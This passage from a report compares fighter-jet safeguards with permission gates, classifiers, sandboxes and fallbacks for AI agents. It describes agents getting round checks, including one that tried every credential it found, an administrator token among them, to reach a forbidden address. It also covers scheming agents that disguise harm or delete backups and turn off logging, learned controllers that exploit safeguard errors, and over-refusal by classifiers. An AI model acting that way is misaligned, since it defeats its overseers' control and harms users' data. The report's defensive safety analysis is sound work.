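### The model and the safe set

Both forms assume that engineers have a trustworthy model of the aircraft and can compute a safe set from it. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee based on a model is invalid if the real system deviates significantly from the model. Engineers can require the aircraft to be safe across a range of errors, such as unknown winds. This shrinks the safe set, which has the same effect as a larger safety buffer in Auto GCAS.

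Computing the safe set is hard because the number of possible states grows quickly with each quantity used to describe the aircraft. One simplified model of an F-16 uses eight, including altitude, roll angle and load. Dividing each into 100 values would give 10¹⁶ combinations, and a computer checking a billion a second would take almost four months to check them all. Predicting a single fallback path from the present state avoids this, but then the safe set includes only the states from which that fallback works.

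### A control barrier function on a fighter

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. They tested their safeguard, Guardrails, on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified to fly with experimental control software. The aircraft flew 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. Singletary is the chief executive of 3Laws, a company that sells safety technology for autonomous systems.

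The team presents Guardrails as a safeguard for both pilots and AI, but a human pilot flew every test. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, so the tests are more relevant to an untrusted controller than ordinary flights would be.

Guardrails combines the path prediction of an implicit switch with the gradual correction of a filter. Its fallback is a level 180-degree turn, which leads away from a forbidden area without changing altitude. The software predicts this turn for the next T seconds and calculates the margin as

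h(x) = min{ h_b(x_T), smallest value of c(x_t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T }

where x_t is the predicted state t seconds into the turn, c(x_t) is the distance from the nearest limit at that moment, and h_b(x_T) is positive only if the aircraft has completed the turn by the end. One tight spot anywhere along the path therefore makes the whole margin small. The software then blends the two commands:

u_act = (1 − λ)u_des + λu_b, with λ = e^(−β · max(0, h))

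The number β sets how early the blending begins. When βh is 3, the fallback supplies 5 percent of the command. At 0.7 it supplies half, and at zero it supplies all of it. Unlike the standard filter, this formula doesn't need the gradient of h or an optimisation in every cycle, so the computer can run it quickly with a fairly detailed model.

| Limit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the aircraft | 0.2 to 4 g | Exceeded by fractions of a g |
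| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Held, with mild bouncing near the limits |
| Geofence (the edge of a forbidden area) | A line across the flight path | Held while the pilot tried to turn across it for about 25 seconds |

Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot tried to breach them several times in ten minutes, and Guardrails repeatedly took control and gave it back.

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 points, apparently not counting the small excesses in load. These happened because the software limited the load it requested, but the aircraft's response overshot the request. A slightly lower limit on the request would have prevented this. The bouncing came from blending the pilot's commands with the fallback's. As the aircraft neared the altitude limit, the fallback pushed it away, then the pilot regained influence and pushed it back. A more abrupt transfer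 of control would have reduced the motion, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority near the limits.

Guardrails also activated relatively far from the minimum altitude, which could become a nuisance in a fighter. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The model did not account for changes in airspeed and none of the limits covered them, so the loss of speed could not trigger the safeguard. A learned controller could likewise stay within every listed limit while endangering the aircraft in a way the limits did not cover.

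With 14 successes in 14 attempts, the lower 95 percent confidence limit on the success rate is about 81 percent. The tests also took place miles above the ground against imaginary boundaries, so an error of a few metres had no consequences. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter that supervised a neural network, but in a simulation of VISTA. The filter altered the network's commands to steer the plane away from another aircraft.

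### AI-flown F-16s

Learned controllers had flown VISTA before the Guardrails tests, under an older and simpler safeguard. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and passes control to a safety pilot. Like Auto GCAS, it works by switching control, but unlike Auto GCAS, it does not return control to whoever was flying when the problem arose.

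Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and the author of its time safety margin handbook, told The Air Current that a trip can be disconcerting because "things still look like they're going bad initially". But he said the trips protected the aircraft so well that every test of the AI counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying. Calspan (2022), a contractor on the aircraft, says the experimental software runs alongside the original flight control computer. Either the safety pilot or the aircraft itself can disconnect the experimental software.

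The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that AI controlled the aircraft on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, ran one of the two AI programmes. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations, and errors of this kind make an independent safeguard necessary.

In September 2023 the AI flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. No team could have certified the AI again after each change, but the safety trips stayed the same throughout.

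The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots could disconnect the AI, and Kohler says they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the AI could still have approached a limit, because the automatic trips work without the pilot and no count of them appears to be public. The pilots would also have been a weak protection against a sudden mistake at close range, because an aircraft at 1,200 miles per hour covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds and an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to respond reliably to a warning.

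The teams therefore also relied on rules. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the AI's suppliers, mentions criteria for breaking off a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI had learned from billions of simulations that had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, and the team added one before the live dogfights. Without such a rule, an AI that had beaten human pilots in simulation might have done so with turns that would break a real F-16.

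The tests have since moved beyond dogfights. The Aviationist (2026) describes VISTA flights that tested missile-evasion software, again with test pilots who could disconnect it. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that in April 2026 AI agents used an infrared sensor to find and intercept other aircraft, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a parallel programme tested improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user.

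VISTA is a single research aircraft, and the Air Force now wants to test AI on several ordinary F-16s through its Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model (VENOM) programme. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) dates the first check flights to June 2026 and the first tests with AI in control to a month later. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the AI.

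DARPA (2026) says that the pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch and that the conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A converted F-16 that already had Auto GCAS may therefore still have it. But DARPA attributes the safety of the tests to the switch and mentions no equivalent of VISTA's 200 monitored limits. If VENOM has no such limits, it depends more on the pilot's attention than VISTA does.

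### Controllers that lean on the safeguard

Pilots may fly lower if they trust Auto GCAS to save them. A learned controller can develop a similar dependence without anything like trust, simply because of how training rewards it. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries many commands and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. If a safeguard is active during training, the reward depends on the command after correction. Oh and colleagues write this as

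r_φ(x, u) = r(x, φ(x, u))

where r is the ordinary reward and φ(x, u) is the command that the safeguard lets through. Two commands that the safeguard turns into the same action therefore earn exactly the same reward, even if one is safe and the other would be fatal without the correction.

Suppose the controller in the earlier minimum-altitude example is rewarded for getting low quickly. A controller that always requests a descent of 30 metres per second earns as much as one that slows its own descent, because the filter slows the aircraft anyway. With the filter off, an aircraft flown by the first controller crosses the minimum altitude 3.3 seconds after starting 100 metres above it.

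Hamilton and colleagues looked for this effect by training 880 controllers. They compared four kinds of safeguard with none, used two learning algorithms, and varied whether the controller received a penalty or a signal that the safeguard had corrected it. They repeated each combination with ten random starting points, then tested every controller 100 times with the safeguard on and off. They concluded that training with a safeguard always carries a risk of dependence. An explicit switch interfered least with learning, and a well-designed reward was still essential.

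What happens after training partly determines whether dependence matters. Oh and colleagues proved that a controller trained with a safeguard can eventually perform as well as the best possible safe controller, provided that the same safeguard stays on. Their proof assumes that the safeguard stops every unsafe command and never alters a safe one. In simulated tests with imperfect versions of this safeguard, they saw no safety violations during training, and the controllers' final performance matched or exceeded that of controllers trained without a safeguard.

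Some controllers benefit from relying on the safeguard. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller chose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. With a safeguard to catch mistakes, it could wait longer and needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps. In a variant with a fixed waiting time, the safeguard intervened on 80.6 percent of the steps in a pendulum-balancing task. A safeguard that intervenes that often is in effect the main controller, and engineers would have to judge its performance as such.

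Other studies found less dependence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a controller for a drifting car, and the filter made fewer corrections as training went on. Early in training, large errors still built up despite the corrections and ended the run, so the controller had a reason to avoid bad commands. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that controllers in a competitive robot game learned to avoid unnecessary corrections. They probably did so because a correction at the wrong moment gives the opponent an advantage.

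Leaving the safeguard out of training does not solve the problem. When *FAITH* (2026) tested this, the controller earned less reward because it had not adapted to the filter, and safety fell slightly. The paper suggests that the controller may have proposed more unsafe commands, making the learned filter harder to train. The controller should therefore train with the safeguard it will have in service, but each correction should carry a penalty.

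Most of this evidence comes from simulated tasks much simpler than flying a fighter. Hamilton and colleagues also found that many published comparisons gave the safeguarded controller an advantage, such as easier starting positions. When they corrected for this, nearly all the claimed improvements disappeared.

A controller might also exploit errors in the safeguard. If the safeguard's model overestimates how well the aircraft can turn, some commands will pass the check and still lead to a crash. A pilot would find such commands only by accident, but a learned controller tries millions of commands and will repeat any that earn reward. Training in a simulator that uses the same model would not reveal the danger, because the simulated aircraft would turn as well as the safeguard predicts. Engineers can reduce the risk by testing against a more detailed model and by setting the limits well away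 from anything the aircraft could hit when they fly the real one.

Dependence on the safeguard is most dangerous when the safeguard disables itself, for example after a sensor fault. A controller that has always relied on corrections may then issue fatal commands, so it needs a second fallback that does not use the faulty sensor, such as the safety pilot on VISTA.

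## When to interrupt an AI agent and what to fall back to

Aircraft safeguards compare measured quantities, such as altitude and load, with limits that engineers set in advance. Few of the dangers in an AI agent's work can be measured this way. The same command to delete a folder may do what the user wanted in one project and destroy a month's work in another. Safeguards for agents therefore mostly evaluate one action at a time, just before other software carries it out.

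### How current safeguards decide

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule on tool calls, such as one that bars anyone from reading a sensitive customer's record without verified authorisation. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* tests such a rule on a demonstration banking agent. The agent already applied the rule to deposit accounts, but its developers never connected it to the loan, brokerage and client-record services they added later. When Microsoft applied the rule to every service, violations fell from 8 percent to zero on 72 test prompts, and the agent still refused no legitimate requests. Stating the rule in the agent's instructions instead reduced violations only to 6 percent.

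A fixed rule needs something definite to check. In other tests, customers pressured the agent by falsely claiming authority, and no field in the data distinguished them from customers whose claims were genuine. For these cases, Microsoft used a classifier, an AI model that reads each request and decides whether to allow it. On 120 new requests, the classifier and a stricter set of instructions each eliminated violations. But the agent wrongly refused 47 percent of legitimate requests with the stricter instructions, compared with 27 percent both with the classifier and with neither measure.

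*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules with an enforced gate for four programming agents. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps, all by the same agent. In one of those steps, the agent tried a forbidden address seven times, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. Most agents stayed within bounds without a gate, but written rules alone might not have stopped this agent.

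Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, combines fixed rules with a classifier in its "auto mode". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the rules allow edits to files inside the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It makes a quick first decision and reasons through the case only if that decision is to block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

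Auto mode stopped 0.4 percent of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

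*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately vague about which files or systems the agent should change. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. The classifier reviewed 160 of them, and among those it missed 70.3 percent of the harmful actions and stopped 31.9 percent of the harmless ones. The other 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Counting those, it missed 81.0 percent of harmful actions. Agents often edited a file directly when the usual command was unavailable, so a rule about commands did not cover everything they could do.

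OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files it can change and blocks network access. A second agent reviews any action that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.

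| Safeguard and test | Source | Harmless actions stopped | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, quick first decision only | Anthropic | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code, full review | Anthropic | 0.4% | 17% |
| Claude Code, vague requests, reviewed actions only | Ji and colleagues | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| Codex, actions leaving the sandbox | Trębacz and colleagues | 0.9% | 9.7% |

Each test used different actions, so these rates can't be used to rank the safeguards. The Codex miss rate comes from synthetic cases, and its false-stop rate treats every denial of a user-approved action as a mistake. The results on the vague requests show how much a safeguard's accuracy depends on the work it supervises.

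### People who approve by habit

Until recently, both products asked a person for approval by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

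The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose company's data is at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But neither fact easily explains the decline during sessions.

Users also turn permission prompts off, as pilots did with ground collision warnings. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval.

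People seem to review more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Many of these rejections are probably about the plan's quality, not its safety, but they show that users read the plans. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a similar change as users gained experience. Experienced users approved everything automatically in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent.

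### Why most stops are needless

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate safeguard mostly stops harmless ones. As an illustration, suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A safeguard with a false-stop rate of 0.4 percent and a detection rate of 90 percent would produce

needless stops = 999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000

correct stops = 100 × 0.9 = 90

Only about one stop in 45 would be correct. Catching all 100 harmful actions would hardly change this, because it would add just ten correct stops. For half of the stops to be correct, the false-stop rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, or one in 11,000 harmless actions.

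If a person had to review every stop, approval fatigue would return, since 44 of every 45 would be false alarms. In auto mode, a refusal normally goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for another way to do the task, so a needless stop leads to a retry. The safeguard is worth having if the average harm it prevents is worse than 44 retries, as the deletion of a customer database certainly would be.

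A sandbox reduces needless stops further because most actions need no judgement. At the rate in OpenAI's example, the reviewer would deny 700 of a million actions, so even if every denial were wrong, there would be far fewer than 4,000 needless stops.

### A nuisance budget for agents

The nuisance budget for pilots is measured in seconds. With an AI agent, an early takeover is a nuisance to the operator rather than the agent, and an operator who finds the safeguard too disruptive may switch it off. The agent's budget should therefore measure how much work the operator loses and how many interruptions need a person.

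Operators think in tasks, so a rate per action can mislead. If a task takes 200 actions and the safeguard wrongly stops 0.4 percent of them, 55 percent of tasks will have at least one needless stop. In OpenAI's example, only three of the seven denials led the agent to stop and ask the user, which is about one interruption in every 17 tasks of this length.

Needless stops also accumulate in long sessions. Auto mode hands over to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. At a false-stop rate of 0.4 percent, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 after about 5,000 actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an unattended run that reaches the limit waits until someone opens the session and answers. An overnight job could lose hours waiting.

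Developers could measure the budget much as the F-16 team did. Experienced operators would watch recordings of agents at work, stop each recording when they would have stopped the agent, and rate how worried they were. The recordings would have to include many harmless sessions that look alarming, like the low-level flights in the F-16 tests. Developers could also vary the false-stop rate between teams and record at what rate more operators start to disable the safeguard or write broad exceptions to it.

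This method has a weakness that the flight tests did not, because test pilots could judge accurately when they were about to hit the ground, while most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Operators can say how much interruption they will accept, but their comfort is a poor guide to how long the safeguard can safely wait before interrupting.

Current models are also poor judges of timing. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,139 simulated agent runs, each leading to irreversible harm. The researchers marked the first sign of danger in each run and the turn at which continuing would make the harm irreversible. On average, the models interrupted before any sign of danger in 46.6 percent of runs and too late in only 0.4 percent. GPT-4o did best, but it interrupted between those two points and identified the risk correctly in only 40.7 percent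 of runs. Alarming words triggered many of the early stops, and the smaller models largely lost their ability to anticipate harm when the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones. Newer models may do better.

An early alarm can be correct about the risk and still be unnecessary. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In one example, a patient asks an agent to adjust the settings of a brain implant, and the detector passes its threshold before the agent acts. The agent then changed the settings without authorisation, but another agent might have told the patient to see a doctor.

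### Why waiting for the last moment transfers badly

Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment to take control because its computer can calculate that moment, and because an alert pilot will nearly always pull up first. A system that overrides an AI agent can't calculate the last safe moment to step in, and it can't rely on the agent to correct itself before then.

An agent's safeguard has no equivalent of the terrain map. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. The command deletes only temporary files in one project, but in another it deletes the source code and its entire history because a file in that project defines "clean" differently. A safeguard that checks only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

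An AI agent that has done no damage can also delete everything with a single command. A diving aircraft, by contrast, gets closer to the ground in each computing cycle, so the software can track how much time is left.

In other cases the harm is spread over many steps that look harmless. An agent might copy customer records to a temporary folder, compress them, give the file an ordinary name and later upload it with other files. The upload may look like the most routine step. If the agent sends the records out one at a time, the safeguard would have to act before the first one, because any later stop would be too late for some customers. *SafePred* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks mostly test immediate violations and leave out delayed or cumulative harm, so good benchmark results are little evidence that a safeguard would catch these cases.

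Waiting is most dangerous if the agent is not well-meaning. A pilot in a dive wants to survive, so delay gives him a chance to correct the mistake, but a hostile agent could use it to delete backups or turn off logging. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against scheming, in which a model hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look benign, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

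### The last reversible step

Auto GCAS checks whether a recovery is still possible. A safeguard for an AI agent could similarly check whether the operator could still undo the agent's work if it stopped now. The last action after which this is possible, the last reversible step, could serve as the counterpart of available time. The agent would work freely through that step, and the safeguard would require a careful review before the next action.

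In symbols, let x⁺ be the state that the proposed action would lead to, and let R be the set of states from which the operator can restore an acceptable state at an acceptable cost. Then

allow the action if x⁺ is in R, and review it otherwise

This has the same form as the switching rule for learned flight controllers, with R in place of the safe set. The safeguard only has to predict whether the operator could undo the agent's next action. It doesn't have to predict the agent's later actions or judge its motives.

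Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, use a closely related idea to train a monitor. They mark three points in each run: the first visible sign of danger, the step that violates the rules, and the "last preventable step", the latest at which an intervention would still prevent the harm. During training, the monitor gets the largest reward for asking a question between the first sign and the violation. At the last preventable step, it is rewarded only for stopping the agent. On five benchmarks the monitor scored 53.0, against 46.2 for its closest open-source rival. The score is the detection rate minus the false-stop rate, so 53 could mean catching 80 percent of unsafe cases while stopping 27 percent of safe ones, which would be far too many needless stops for everyday work.

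Gu and colleagues used an AI model to mark the last preventable step in recorded runs. A safeguard can't do this during a live run because it doesn't have the later steps. It can check whether the next action is reversible, so reversibility is the more practical rule if such checks are reliable.

**How many reviews it would need.** Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of almost a million tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In the earlier illustration, that would mean 8,000 reviews. If a classifier wrongly refused 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, there would be about 32 needless stops instead of 4,000. But irreversible actions are probably harder to judge than average. If the classifier wrongly refused 31.9 percent, the rate Ji and colleagues measured on vague requests, there would be about 2,500 needless stops.

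In one test, basing approval requests on how reversible an action is did not reduce their number. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible, and replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see when a safeguard based on these classes would have required approval. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before any change. The safeguard caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a specific action, while the simple rule caught 18. All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read data. The safeguard also required approval for actions that the operator could compensate for at a known cost, so a rule limited to irreversible actions would make fewer requests.

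One of the researchers, with help from an AI model, reviewed 148 of the ratings of how reversible the tools' actions are. He agreed with only 75 of them, and where he disagreed, he usually thought the action was harder to undo. Reversibility is hard to judge partly because it depends on the circumstances. Restoring a saved copy of a file worked when nobody had changed the file since, but it erased a colleague's later edits in every test that included them. Closing a browser tab lost an unsaved draft in some browsers but not others.

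A backup cannot restore everything. A secret that has been read remains known after the file that contained it is restored. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore separates the state of the outside world from what the agent has learned, because the two roll back differently. Restoring an agent to a saved point can also cause new harm. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents issue different commands after such a restore, so checks for duplicate requests may miss a repeated payment and a customer could be charged twice.

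The rule should therefore count as irreversible any action that removes the means of undoing others, such as deleting a backup. It should also limit the total amount of reversible change, since an operator who can undo one edit may not be able to undo 10,000. Even with these additions, the agent may do damage that is repairable but expensive, such as taking a website down for an hour.

Reversibility is a better guide to how carefully to review an action than to whether to allow it. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) likewise treats it as one of several criteria. He recommends automatic intervention when the harm is hard to undo, the necessary information is available beforehand and the rule is clear. Ambiguous cases with serious consequences should go to a person.

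### Trying the action on a copy first

A safeguard can avoid much of this guesswork by carrying out the action where it can be undone. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which saves the state of the agent's sandbox and runs the proposed command there with the network disconnected. Caper records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and where it tried to connect. A separate AI model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves them, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason for the rejection.

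To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each had a harmless version with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3 to 94.1 percent with six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0 percent of the harmless versions. On a second benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7 percent with Caper, at least 14.8 percent with the other systems, and 19.7 percent with no approval.

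Observing the effects mainly reduced false stops. When the same model had to predict a command's effects from the files, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but the model blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins. Its predictions were uncertain, so it blocked more commands, much as an aircraft system needs a larger safety buffer when its terrain map is poor.

The method adds about half a second to each approved command, on top of roughly three seconds for the approval decision. It can't cover effects outside the sandbox, such as a payment or a message. A hostile program might also detect that it is running in a test and do nothing harmful until later. Neither benchmark included such a program.

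### What to fall back to

Auto GCAS can nearly always fall back on a climb, and other machines have equally simple safe states. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a failed train, which stops before its operator takes it out of service. Stopping an AI agent is less reliably safe because the systems it was changing keep running.

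The mildest fallback is to refuse one action and let the agent continue. In OpenAI's example, the agent found a safer way after four of the seven denials. Refusing a single action works well for honest mistakes, but a determined agent can try again, like the one that tried every credential it could find. The limit on repeated refusals in Claude Code and Codex is meant to catch such an agent.

A pause leaves everything as it is while a person looks, but it is safe only if nothing gets worse in the meantime. Restricting the agent to reading is often more useful, because the agent can still help explain what happened. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists a read-only mode for Codex. The restriction must also cover the network, since an agent that has read a secret can leak it in the address of a web page it visits.

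Returning to a saved state undoes the agent's changes, if someone saved the state beforehand. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design that saves the state before every destructive action, and recommends human approval for external effects such as emails, which restoring a saved state can't undo. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, the safeguard withheld an edit if it couldn't save a copy first. By contrast, Auto GCAS does not intervene when it can't verify its data, because a competent pilot is still flying.

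Some changes can't be erased and need a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes earlier systems that prepare compensating actions when they plan the work and carry them out in reverse order after a failure. POLAR itself works out the recovery steps before the action and shows them to whoever has to approve it. The reviewer can then check the fallback while there is still time to choose another.

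The safeguard can also hand the work to a person or to a simpler system, such as a tested script. A script acts immediately but handles only the cases its author foresaw. A person can deal with unforeseen situations, after taking time to understand them.

### An agent stopped halfway through a database migration

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move a million customer addresses from an old database table to a new one. The agent makes a backup and starts copying. After 600,000 addresses it wrongly concludes that it has finished and switches the shop to the new table. Five minutes later it tries to delete the old table, and the safeguard blocks the command.

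The refusal comes at the last reversible step, because the old table holds the only up-to-date copy of 400,000 addresses. But the shop is now running on an incomplete table, and those 400,000 customers can't place orders. The backup is 30 minutes old, and customers are changing 20 addresses a minute.

| Fallback | Result |
|---|---|
| Refuse the deletion only | The agent may notice its mistake and copy the rest, or find another way to delete the table |
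| Pause the agent | 400,000 customers can't order until someone responds |
| Restrict the agent to reading | The same, but the agent can report how far it got |
| Restore the backup | The shop works again but loses about 600 address changes |
| Hand over to a person | The person can choose the best repair, but the shop stays broken while they work out what happened |
| Run a prepared script | The shop returns to the old table, and the script transfers the 100 or so changes made since the switch |

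The script does the least damage, but only if someone wrote and tested it before the migration began. It also depends on the old table, so the plan should keep that table for some time after the switch.

Experiments by Waghmare and Sufi support this kind of targeted repair. Once a database had made a change permanent, its ordinary undo command no longer worked. A reverse update based on saved values still worked, and it skipped any record that someone had changed in the meantime. But deleting a newly created table also deleted a record that someone had since added to it.

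Whether to stop at a given point depends on what stopping there would cost. Let p be the probability that the next action is harmful, H the cost of that harm and S the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

p × H > S

If H is $100,000 and stopping between two stages of the migration costs $100, the safeguard should stop the agent at any suspicion above 0.1 percent. If stopping mid-stage costs $20,000, the threshold rises to 20 percent. The safeguard should therefore check most strictly before a stage begins, and each stage should end with the shop in working order. Tolerating more suspicion mid-stage would be risky, because a hostile agent could wait until stopping is expensive. A prepared script avoids this risk by keeping S, the cost of stopping, low throughout.

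Trying the migration on a copy first would reveal some errors. In one test by Wu and colleagues, a migration command also secretly deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. Caper blocked it because the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the legitimate part. But customers don't change their addresses in a copy, so a trial run would not reveal every problem of a live migration.

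Anthropic lists attempted migrations of a production database among its own past incidents, and it still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Because people approve prompts by habit, users should probably review the whole plan, including its fallbacks, before the agent starts.

### Tests of graded fallbacks

Several designs use a series of fallbacks, from mild to severe. *Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) gives an agent five "gears" that determine how much it may do, and adds four levels of outside control. In 10,000 simulated runs of a cell with three assembly robots, this system detected 99.6 percent of anomalies, compared with 2.1 percent for a system designed for a single agent, and detected them 3.5 times faster. These results concern detection, so they do not show whether a graded response did less damage than a simple stop would have.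 A robot arm can also usually stop safely, unlike an agent halfway through a migration.

The comparison by Wu and colleagues is more informative about the fallback itself. One of the systems they tested, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets the agent decide whether to undo them. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those tasks ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of them ended in harm. Returning to a saved state worked nearly every time the agent used it, and most of the harm came from leaving that decision to the agent.

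## Who may overrule or switch off an AI agent's safeguard

An F-16 pilot can switch Auto GCAS off, stop a recovery, start one manually and keep flying afterwards, because he is in charge of the aircraft as well as being the one whose flying the system monitors. With an AI agent, the operator is in charge and the agent is monitored, so the equivalent of the pilot's off-switch is one held by the operator. If the agent controlled the switch, a fault in the agent could also disable the protection against that fault.

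Two other parties may have a claim to these powers: the user, who gives the agent its task, and the developer, the company that trained the model or built the agent's software. A programmer who runs an agent on her own laptop is both user and operator. In a large company, the user may be an employee who wants a job finished, while the operator is the employer, who pays for any damage.

### Four powers and who should hold them

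The allocation below follows from who bears the harm and who is likely to know that the safeguard is wrong.

| Power | Agent | User | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the safeguard off | No | Only if also the operator | Yes, for a limited time | Sets a minimum that operators can't remove |
| Countermand one stop | No, but it may appeal | For actions the user could take personally | Yes | No |
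| Stop the agent by hand | Its own work only | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a fault affecting many operators |
| Let the agent resume | After a single refusal | After the user's own stop | After any other stop | After the developer's own stop |

Operators need to be able to switch off a safeguard because it can be faulty or badly suited to their work. If they can't, they may write exceptions so broad that little protection remains. But a pilot who switches off Auto GCAS mainly risks his own life, whereas an operator may be risking customers' data or money. This is a reason for the developer to require some safeguards that operators can't switch off. Because the developer doesn't know each operator's circumstances, these should cover only dangers that vary little between operators, such as an agent deleting the record of its own actions.

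Overruling a stop is a narrower power than switching off the safeguard, because it allows one action and leaves the safeguard on for the next. Users should be able to approve only actions they could take themselves. Otherwise an employee with no access to the payroll could change it by approving an agent's request to do so.

The F-16 test team restricted the pilot's override after finding that a slight stick movement could defeat a recovery. A person who approves an agent's requests by habit poses a similar danger. An override should therefore take some deliberate effort, such as typing the name of the database the agent is about to delete. Such a step would be impractical in a cockpit, but a blocked agent can usually wait a minute.

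More people should have the power to stop an agent manually than any other power over it, because missing a necessary stop may do far more harm than a needless stop, which usually wastes some work. A manual stop should trigger a prepared fallback instead of simply cutting the agent off.

It is less obvious whether the agent should be able to stop itself. The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines a well-behaved agent as one that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the condition against causing it, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to ordinary work, where an agent that detects contradictory instructions should be able to stop, much as a disoriented pilot can press the recovery button. The agent might also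 stop whenever a task is difficult, but the operator can detect this from how often it stops. It should not be able to stop other agents, because one faulty agent could then halt them all.

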